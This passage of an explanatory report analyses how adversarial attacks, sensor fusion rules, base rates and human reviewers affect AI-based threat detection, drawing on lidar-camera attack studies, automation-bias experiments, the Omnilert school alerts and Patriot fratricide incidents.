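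The loss of accuracy is small compared with those on the leaderboard, and the team's 6,000 measured samples are better evidence than simulated ones. But the abstract does not make clear whether the attacker knew about the defence. It lists FGSM, PGD and a transfer attack as the tests, none of which is adaptive unless computed through all three parts of the defence.

If each part independently stopped 55 percent of attacks, a figure invented for illustration, about 9 percent would get through all three. But an attacker who knew the defence could search for one input that passed every part at once, so the parts would not act independently. Adaptive attacks have also broken defences of the same kinds as the denoising network and the anomaly check. The 9.2 percent is therefore best read as the success rate of the attacks the team tried, and a capable opponent's rate could be much higher.

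The classifier also only had to distinguish three types of air target, an easier task than a military radar would face. The result would be more convincing if an independent team with full details of the defence had tried to break it and reported both success rates.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded this kind of independent testing. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, supported work on new defences and tools to evaluate them. The public results include Armory, a software testbed for running attacks against defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places.

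APRICOT captures the effects of printing, light and viewing angle that digital tests leave out, but its patches are fixed, so a tester cannot adapt them to a new defence. Armory lets a tester compute a new attack against each defence, but mostly on digital inputs. For a test that is both physical and adaptive, someone would have to compute a patch against the finished defence, print it and film it outdoors, which is slow and expensive.

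DARPA's later SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) comes closer to that. It aims to build a red team, a group that plays the opponent, to assess AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions. Such a team could attack the sensor, the classifier and the operators together, as a real opponent would. Its most useful findings would concern weaknesses in military systems, so they are less likely than GARD's tools to become public.

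## Combining sensors and setting the alarm threshold

No defence inside the classifier can correct a convincing false echo, which is one reason to add a second sensor. How much the second sensor helps depends on whether the two sensors tend to fail together and on the rule that combines their readings into one alarm decision.

### Requiring both or accepting either

Suppose two sensors watch the same area. On each look, each sensor has a 90 percent chance of detecting a threat that is present and a 1 percent chance of giving a false alarm when there is no threat. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

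If the system raises an alarm only when both sensors do, it detects 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of threats, and its false-alarm rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, the system misses a threat only when both sensors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, of the time. It therefore detects 99 percent of threats, but its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.

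Suppose an opponent interferes with one sensor. Blinding it, by camouflage or jamming, cuts its detection rate to 10 percent. Spoofing makes it report a threat on every look. The last column of the table shows the results of adding a third sensor of the same quality and taking a majority vote, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the most basic way to settle disagreements between sensors.

| | Both must agree | Either is enough | Two of three |
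|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected, no attack | 81% | 99% | 97.2% |
| False alarms, no attack | 0.01% | 1.99% | 0.03% |
| Threats detected, one sensor blinded | 9% | 91% | 82.8% |
| False alarms, one sensor spoofed | 1% | 100% | 1.99% |

Each rule for combining two sensors protects against only one of the opponent's aims, which are to fake a detection or to hide something. If both sensors must agree before the alarm sounds, spoofing one is not enough to cause a false alarm, but an opponent can hide something by defeating just one. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, hiding something requires defeating both, but an opponent can cause a false alarm by spoofing one.

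The majority vote works fairly well against both blinding and spoofing as long as the opponent reaches only one of the three sensors. Blinding two sensors cuts detection to 17 percent, and spoofing two produces an alarm on every look.

A sensor that alarms constantly is also easy to notice. Operators would switch it off and rely on the other sensor, so a careful opponent would fake one target at a time. Blinding a sensor can be harder to notice because a missed threat triggers no alarm.

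### Errors with a common cause

The figure of 0.01 percent comes from multiplying two error rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. If each sensor errs with probability e and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both err together with probability e² + ρ × e × (1 − e).

| Correlation between errors | Threats that both sensors miss | Harmless looks on which both give a false alarm |
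|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

When an alarm requires both sensors to agree, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors can make false alarms eleven times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. A small correlation matters more when individual errors are rare, because a single shared cause can easily produce more joint false alarms than chance does. If one harmless look in a thousand contains a flock of birds that fools both sensors, the joint false-alarm rate is at least 0.1 percent, however good the sensors are otherwise.

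Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer causes of error. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed patch on a vehicle would not fool a radar that images the ground or a receiver that picks up radio signals. They also suggest running separate models on the same picture at several scales and combining the results. This should help against a pattern that works at only one scale. However, all the models depend on one camera, so fog or a false signal in the picture affects them all.

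Experiments on self-driving cars had already cast doubt on the RAND team's 2022 claim that adversarial attacks were limited to one type of sensor and that a system with several types would probably defeat them.

### Hiding from a camera and a lidar at once

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Designers often treat this combination as a defence because they assume an opponent cannot deceive every sensor at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested this assumption by looking for one object that both sensors would miss.

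A sticker changes an object's colour but hardly affects lidar. Researchers instead changed the object's shape, which affects both the camera image and the positions of the lidar points. Starting from a computer model of an ordinary object such as a traffic cone, they simulated what each sensor would record and used gradients to adjust the surface until the fused system no longer reported the object. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the system.

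| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Simulated objects in 100 recorded road scenes for each of three object types | Over 91% success |
| Objects computed for one fusion algorithm and tested on another | About 75% success on average |
| 3D-printed object, lidar on a real vehicle | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| 3D-printed object in a miniature scene, both sensors, 20 positions | 85–90% success |
| Driving simulator, 100 runs | Collision in every run, compared with none for a normal cone |

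These results refute the general claim that fusion prevents such attacks, but they are weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a road. The only physical test with both sensors used a miniature scene and 20 positions, and the 108 lidar frames are probably not independent. The attack also did not target radar. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a car may have a separate emergency brake based on radar or ultrasound, though they cite a study in which such brakes failed to prevent 60 percent of crashes.

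The method also requires the attacker to build the object. Someone who wants to hide an existing truck cannot easily reshape it. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, still calls deceiving both sensors with a single method a significant challenge. It says that existing methods often need separate tools, such as stickers and lasers, which adds cost and complexity.

### Making two sensors agree on a fake

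To fake an object, an opponent has to create matching evidence in both sensors. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) inserted a false object into camera pictures and a matching cluster of points at the same place in the lidar data. The fused system accepted the fake in 342 of 400 recorded road scenes (85.5 percent). In the worked example, the rule that both sensors must agree would let through 1 percent of fakes if the opponent controlled only one sensor.

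Khan simulated the effect of two spoofing devices on the data rather than building them. An opponent would have to aim both devices at a moving car and keep the two false signals aligned, and the experiment does not measure how often that would work. It does show that the fusion software had no effective way to reject a fake once the two sensors agreed.

Sometimes an attacker needs to deceive only one sensor because the other can't detect the false data. A camera measures direction well but not distance, so if it sees a car, false lidar points anywhere along the same line of sight are consistent with the image. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) calls this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a box in an image covers. The study tested the attack on eight perception algorithms and reports that an attacker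 can carry it out physically with limited knowledge of the target.

A second sensor can check the first only on quantities that both measure. For example, a camera can confirm that a radar target exists and lies in the right direction, but it may not be able to check the target's range.

### When the network does the combining

The rules in the worked example combine finished decisions. Newer systems often combine the sensors earlier, inside a neural network. The network converts the picture and the lidar points into two sets of numbers, called features, then merges them and computes one set of detections. This can be more accurate, but according to Cao and colleagues, fixed rules are easier to inspect and let designers add safety measures.

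Merging features also lets an error in one sensor affect the final result. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) computed patches against the camera alone and left the lidar data untouched. Lidar normally contributes more to this task, so one might expect a camera-only attack to have little effect.

With a patch on the target object, the average detection score of six fusion models fell 79 percent, from 0.728 to 0.156. The score of a camera-only model fell 90 percent, from 0.955 to 0.095, so the fusion models' unaffected lidar reduced the loss surprisingly little. If the lidar had made its own decision and a detection by either sensor had been enough to raise the alarm, a patch that affected only the camera image could not have hidden the object.

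The design of the fusion model mattered more when the patch was on the road or a wall rather than on the object. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one model and from 0.886 to 0.553 in another, but hardly changed in the other four. Testers who tried only background patches would have concluded that those four were secure.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed people crossing a closed road with and without printed patches. They used these photographs to replace the front-camera images in 30 frames of an existing recording, choosing positions that matched its lidar data. With the patches, the average score for the three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The substitution is reasonable because a flat print barely changes the distances that lidar measures, but the photographs and lidar data came from different scenes.

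*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars, only six of which attacked the fusion step. Most of the 48 relied on recorded data or simulation. Researchers who had successfully attacked a single sensor sometimes recommended fusion as a defense, often without testing it.

The review covers only road vehicles, whose sensors view a scene from almost the same place. A security site can put its radar and cameras far apart, which should make it harder for one object or device to deceive them all. The published attacks therefore justify testing a site's fusion, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail.

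### What the Uber system did with its sensors

The sensors on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 failed to produce a useful combined picture, even though nobody had attacked the car. The NTSB, the US agency that investigated the crash, published a log of the software's output about the woman, who was pushing her bicycle across the road.

| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted movement |
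|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
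| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's path |

The car's radar first detected the pedestrian from about 110 metres away. Each time the software relabelled her, it discarded her earlier positions, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane, so software that kept her earlier positions would easily have detected her movement.

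Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system relied on each sensor's detections as they appeared instead of fusing them. The NTSB says it did fuse them, with a scheme that prioritised certain sensors and recent observations. Both may be describing the same behaviour, since a scheme that passes on one sensor's label at a time makes little use of the others.

The RAND team also says that two of the three sensors failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, and takes this as evidence that majority voting can fail. The log supports the narrower conclusion that a vote on her label would have failed, because the system never labelled her a pedestrian. Radar and lidar both located her more than five seconds before impact, so a vote on whether something was there would have succeeded, though neither vote would have predicted where she was going.

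Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep an internal model of the objects around it and match each new detection to an object already in the model, whatever its current label. Uber claimed that its revised software, which does keep earlier positions, would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, or within about 1.6 seconds of the first radar detection (Fortune, 2019).

When Uber's software recognised an emergency, it also suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that the car would make extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Like the rule that both sensors must agree, the delay reduced false alarms but hindered the response to real ones. It took up one of the last 1.2 seconds before the collision, although by then the system could no longer have avoided the collision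 within its own braking limit.

### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

A false-alarm rate applies to each look, and a system that runs continuously and looks once every ten seconds makes about 3.16 million looks a year. The two sensors in the worked example would produce about 316 false alarms a year if both had to agree, and about 62,800, or 172 a day, if either could trigger an alarm alone.

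Raising a single sensor's threshold to get a false-alarm rate of one in a million can make the sensor miss most threats. The invented drone detector from the start, whose scores averaged 0 for birds and 2 for drones, would need a threshold of 4.75 and would then miss 99.7 percent of drones. Requiring three of the independent sensors to agree gives the same false-alarm rate and still detects 72.9 percent of threats.

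Even a false-alarm rate of one in a million means about three false alarms a year. If the event happens once a century and the system never misses it, a century of watching produces one real alarm and about 316 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 1 in 317, or about 0.3 percent.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate, here the share of looks on which the event is present, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

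P(real | alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If the event is present for a single look, the fraction of looks that contain a real event, b, is about 1 in 316 million. A detector that is wrong on only one look in a million can still be wrong in 99.7 percent of its alarms, because harmless looks far outnumber real events.

### What further evidence does

Further evidence is easiest to add using odds. The odds after the first alarm are 1 to 316. Each new piece of evidence multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the threat is real divided by its probability if there is no threat. If a sensor detects 90 percent of threats and gives false alarms for 1 percent of non-threats, a confirmation from it multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.01, or 90. If the sensor reports nothing, the multiplier is 0.1 / 0.99, or about 0.1.

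| Evidence after the first alarm | Chance that the event is real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| One independent sensor reports nothing | 0.03% |
| One independent sensor confirms | 22% |
| Two independent sensors confirm | 96% |
| One sensor confirms, but would also confirm 30% of false alarms | 0.9% |

Missile-warning systems look for confirmation from a second type of sensor because independent confirmation is strong evidence. Confirmation is much weaker evidence when the sensors share a cause of error, as the last row shows. If whatever triggered the first alarm also triggers the second sensor 30 percent of the time, the multiplier is 3 instead of 90. An opponent who can feed both sensors the same fake brings the multiplier close to 1, so the confirmation adds almost nothing.

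The base rate is also uncertain. Nobody can measure how often a once-a-century event occurs by waiting for examples, and the risk may change with circumstances. If the event were expected once a year instead of once a century, the first alarm would have a 24 percent chance of being real rather than 0.3 percent. The detector's output would be the same in both cases, so its makers cannot say how trustworthy an alarm is without a separate estimate of how often the event occurs.

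A low probability does not make an alarm worthless. If p is the chance that the event is real, acting reduces expected harm when

p × (harm from ignoring a real event) > (1 − p) × (harm from acting on a false alarm)

If an alarm has a 0.3 percent chance of being real, acting on it is justified if ignoring a real event would be more than 316 times as harmful as acting on a false alarm. This condition is easy to meet when acting means pointing a camera at the sky, but very hard to meet when it means firing a weapon. A system can reasonably use a low threshold for collecting more evidence and a much higher one for any irreversible response.

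### What failure-free tests can prove

These calculations all assume the error rates are known, but testers have to estimate them. Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the error rate. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n.

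In Cao and colleagues' driving simulator, 100 runs produced no collisions with a normal cone, but the true collision rate could still be about 3 percent. To support a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a detector needs about 3 million looks without a false alarm, which would take 347 days at one look every ten seconds. A detector whose true rate was exactly one in a million would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, so a detector needs a much lower rate to be likely to pass.

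About 300 clean trials can show that one sensor's false-alarm rate is no higher than 1 percent. If two sensors each meet that limit and their errors are independent, their joint false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.01 percent, which would take about 30,000 clean trials to establish directly. Separate tests provide no evidence that the errors are independent, because only trials in which both sensors watch the same scene can reveal a common cause of error.

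The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. No car had hit a pedestrian in the 37 other crashes and incidents that the company had recorded in autonomous mode at all its test sites since September 2016. Even if the software had driven all 50,000 trips, the formula would have allowed for up to one such collision in about 17,000 trips.

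It would have been more useful to know how many of those trips included a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crossing. If none did, the test record placed no limit on how often the car would fail in that situation. An opponent would look for such gaps. When an event is rare, there may be no real examples for testing how often a detector misses it.

Consecutive looks are also rarely independent. A year of watching one site gives 3 million looks but covers only one winter. If snow causes errors, the relevant number of trials may be closer to the number of snowfalls than to the number of looks.

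### Decoys that use up the checkers' time

When a person has to check every alarm, decoys can keep that person from reaching a real threat in time. Suppose an operator needs two minutes per alarm and so can check 30 an hour. An opponent sends enough decoys to cause 300 alarms in an hour, one of which is a real threat. If the operator checks them in random order, the real threat has a 10 percent chance of being checked within the hour. If the system accepts an alarm from either sensor and detects 99 percent of threats, the operator then checks only 9.9 percent of threats in time. The decoys work almost as well as blinding one sensor would if the system required both to agree, and the opponent doesn't have to hide anything.

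If decoys score as high as the real threat, checking the highest scores first does not help, and raising the threshold removes the threat along with the decoys. Requiring both sensors to agree filters out decoys that imitate a threat to only one sensor, but not those that resemble it closely enough in both. People's responses to a long run of false alarms can reduce detection further.

Russia has used such decoys on a large scale since 2024. Maurin describes foam or wooden drones that carry no explosives and have a lens that makes their radar echo resemble an armed drone's. According to media reports he cites, they made up about half of the drones in attacks on Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends at least 50 times what the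 decoy cost.

Cheaper weapons reduce the need to identify decoys. Ukraine now has interceptor drones that cost $2,500. If one is usually enough to shoot down a $10,000 decoy, the defender spends less than the attacker and can attack everything that approaches. This makes sense during a raid in which about half the targets are armed, but not when real threats are rare and most alarms come from birds or airliners.

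The evidence that decoys use up missiles is stronger than the evidence that they exhaust operators' attention. Maurin presents the effect on analysts as a hypothesis. In RAND's scenario, the defenders eventually have to ignore the system, but this is an assumption, not a measurement. A test of the effect would have to count the real threats a team of operators misses as the number of decoys rises, with the sensors and the classifier unchanged.

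## People who check the alarms

In many security systems, a person must confirm an alarm before anyone acts on it. This check can remove false alarms but cannot recover missed detections, because the reviewer never sees an object that scored below the threshold. The reviewer can also add misses by rejecting real detections. If a detector finds 90 percent of guns and the reviewer confirms 95 percent of those, the two together catch 85.5 percent.

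### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to look at the evidence before someone has to act. They also need evidence that does not come from the classifier, such as a phone call to someone at the scene or a reading from another sensor, because they cannot detect a convincing fake from the picture alone.

The reviewer has to know what both threats and harmless objects look like through the particular sensor. The reviewer also needs the authority to disagree with an alarm, as a Soviet officer did in 1983 when he judged a missile warning false. The rejection then has to reach everyone who might act on the alarm.

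A reviewer may not exercise their own judgment on every alarm. Suppose a reviewer rejects 90 percent of the false alarms they examine but accepts half of all alarms without examining them. They would reject only 45 percent of false alarms, although the organisation's records would show that a person reviewed every alarm.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured it in 80 students who monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended an action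 that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

Professionals make the same kind of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong.

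| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was correct, but more than doubled accuracy when it was wrong. The most experienced group still got more than half of those cases wrong. The categories form a scale, so a wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer. Security staff may behave differently from radiologists, though few security staff have comparable training in reading images.

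Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off as experience grew. The participants were members of the public, so the findings apply more to new users than to trained crews. They suggest that a short introduction to a system could make automation bias worse.

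### Distrust after false alarms

A long run of false alarms can have the opposite effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had three groups of participants work on a demanding task while alarms went off, and told each group what share of its alarms were real (25, 50 or 75 percent). About 90 percent of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. If someone answers a quarter of the alarms and cannot tell which are real, they miss three-quarters of the real events.

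Frequent false alarms do not seem to make air traffic controllers less responsive to real ones. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues analysed 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 45 percent of which were false. Control centres with more false warnings also had more warnings that nobody acted on, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at those centres ignored real warnings or reacted more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning appeared.

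The controllers could see the traffic, whereas the laboratory participants had little information besides the alarm. Frequent false alarms may therefore do less harm when operators have other evidence. But about half of the controllers' warnings were real, so their record does not show how people would respond when nearly every alarm is false, as happens when the event is very rare.

Even people who examine every picture carefully miss more threats when threats are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked observers to search cluttered images for tools. The observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A classifier that forwards only suspicious pictures can reduce this problem, because a larger share of the pictures a person sees will contain a real threat.

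### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, software that scans school security cameras for guns raised an alarm about 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He was holding a bag of crisps. Maryland's Inspector General for Education later found that the software, made by Omnilert, had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, according to the local news site The Banner. A company spokesperson also mentioned the lighting on the bag.

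The table combines the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* with details from a lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff pass the alert to school and police personnel |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it |
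| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

At least six police cars went to the school. According to the lawsuit, officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

Omnilert's reviewers had failed to recognise the crisp packet, but the people responsible for the decision corrected the mistake within two minutes. They had time, a usable picture, the skill to interpret it and formal authority to cancel the alert. The armed response went ahead because the alert had also gone to people who were not responsible for that decision. Five people from the school system and ten from the police received it. The district says that other staff receive alerts and cancellations only for information.

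The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The Inspector General found that enlarging it on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer describes the call as overriding the cancellation. On either account, the system let someone revive a cancelled alarm without first speaking to the people who had cancelled it.

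The responding officers received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. It omitted the uncertainty of the original alert, which according to the lawsuit carried a 90 percent score, and the fact that three people had rejected the alarm. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports the lawsuit's claim that the officers had not seen the cancellation. The lawsuit also claims that they had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

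The officers' remarks suggest that they already distrusted the system. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that one told the students "AI is not the best" after the search. Any doubts they had beforehand did not lead to a more cautious approach. Police who hear of an armed person have good reason to prepare for one, so it is safest to stop a false alarm before it reaches them. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a similar concern from the Inspector General, who found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

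Omnilert and the district's superintendent at the time said the system had worked as intended, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. That is a fair description of the first two minutes, but a safe design must also ensure that a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert and cannot be missed. The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance records, so investigators could not confirm this.

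The Inspector General also found no racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes this finding. According to The Banner, the finding rests on the software analyzing objects and not taking race into account. That rules out race as a deliberate input, but a learned classifier can still make more errors for one group than another if, for example, it was trained on fewer pictures of dark hands holding objects. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups would test for this.

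### How many of the alerts were false

The lawsuit claims that more than 99 percent of the county's alerts were false positives. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) gives more precise figures from the Inspector General. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts it passed on to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. About 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects therefore reached the district, and fewer than four required a call. The software was not necessarily wrong about all the others, since some were replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look.

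The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day, which is about one per school every two weeks across 165 schools. The central safety staff would therefore get daily practice in judging alerts, while a principal would see only a few a month and almost never a real gun. That is a good reason to leave the decision to the central staff. However, real guns would be about as rare among their alerts as tools were in the search experiment when observers missed 30 percent of the tools. The published figures don't show how many real guns the software or its reviewers have missed.

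### A shooting without an alarm

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student and wounded another before killing himself. Omnilert's software was running at the school but did not detect his gun (Undark, *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026), so the reviewers had no alarm to check.

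The CNN reporter Musa wrote that, according to district officials, the shooter was too far from the cameras. Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible and denied that the software had failed to recognise it. The difference matters because a better camera or classifier might detect a distant gun but cannot detect one that is out of view.

According to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, Omnilert also blamed the district's choice of cameras on which to run the software, and pointed out that the same camera later raised an alarm when police officers drew their guns. The later alarm shows that the equipment was working, but not that the camera could have detected a handgun wherever the shooter was standing. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026, according to the local television station WTVF. He argues that the company did not adequately disclose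 the limits imposed by camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon.

The review in Baltimore County took one to two minutes, so a similar review would have ended too late even if the alarm had come at the first shot. Software that looks for visible guns can give people time to respond only if someone shows a gun well before firing it. Omnilert says it sends anything that might be a firearm to people for review because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, but no alarm threshold would have helped if the gun was out of view.

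### What regulators have established

Buyers have little independent evidence about how often these systems work. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that gun-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

The US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, whose entrance scanners missed the knife used in a school stabbing, of making claims that went beyond the evidence. The proposed settlement bans the company from making unsupported claims about its products' ability to detect weapons and requires it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) describes the action as a complaint filed with a stipulated order, meaning that Evolv agreed to the terms, so there was no court finding on how accurate the scanners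 were. The district where the stabbing took place replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors.

Maryland is studying how its middle and high schools detect weapons and report them to the police. The state's school-safety agency spent the first year recording which systems schools use and planned to finish its evaluation and recommendations in December 2026 (MCSS, 2025). A useful evaluation would have to include tests with concealed, partly visible and distant weapons, because alarm records alone don't show which weapons a system missed.

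### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented failures of human supervision in air defence involve Patriot, a US system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its classifier labelled each radar track using rules that engineers had written about features such as speed and flight path. The case is therefore evidence about how people supervise automation, not about machine learning.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the software had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that label were broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The battery also asked the aircraft for an electronic identification signal but received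 no reply.

The crew had about one minute to decide. Their picture of the surrounding airspace was limited because the battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have changed its label if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the crew had a strong reason not to wait, because they believed a missile was heading for their radar.

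On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that crews were keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire on its own. When a commander ordered the launchers made ready, the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The people involved thought they would still get to decide whether to fire, but the order had removed the last human check.

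The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that Patriot had successfully engaged eight of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and probably the ninth. In the same campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile. The board estimated that, with up to 60 Patriot units in the area, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very low error rate could cause deaths.

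The board criticised the poor performance of the electronic identification system and the lack of a shared picture of the airspace. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more human oversight and control.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) why more oversight is hard to achieve. He argues that automation had turned operators into supervisors without giving them the training or tools to supervise. Crews practised fixed drills when they needed the expertise to recognise a doubtful track, and the organisation encouraged uncritical trust in the software. Tests before the war had already shown that the system misclassified tracks. Hawley doubts that people can watch a reliable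 system for long periods and then intervene effectively within seconds.

His argument fits the laboratory findings. A US F-16 also fired at a Patriot radar that had targeted it, but three incidents in one war cannot show how often better-trained crews would have stopped the errors. A learned classifier could make supervision harder still, because an instructor can explain a written rule about speed or direction to a crew but often cannot say which features a neural network used.

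### When people see through a disguise

People tend to do better than classifiers when a disguise, such as zebra stripes on a truck, leaves a familiar shape intact. In *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks on distorted photographs. A network trained on one kind of distortion did better than people on that kind but often failed on others. For example, a network trained on images with scattered black and white pixels did poorly on images with a different type of visual noise.

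This advantage depends on how long people look. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) showed people altered images for less than a tenth of a second and found that some of the changes that fooled networks also led people to make more errors. An operator who glances at a row of small pictures may therefore be easier to fool than one who studies a single large picture.

People lose much of their advantage over classifiers with SAR images, which look unfamiliar even when the object is not disguised. The published studies of reflectors did not test whether trained analysts would recognise an altered vehicle. An analyst who finds an image ambiguous may also be more likely to accept the classifier's label.

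An operator is no better than the detector at spotting a well-faked radar track, because its symbol on the screen looks like a real aircraft's no matter how long the operator studies it.

Adding a person can make decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people alone were better than the system, and worse than the system alone when the system was better.

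This average covers many tasks unrelated to security, but it supports assigning work by type of input. A person should make the final decision about an oddly painted truck in a clear video. If the only evidence is a radar track, the operator needs another sensor and enough time to use it.

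## Learned systems in missile warning

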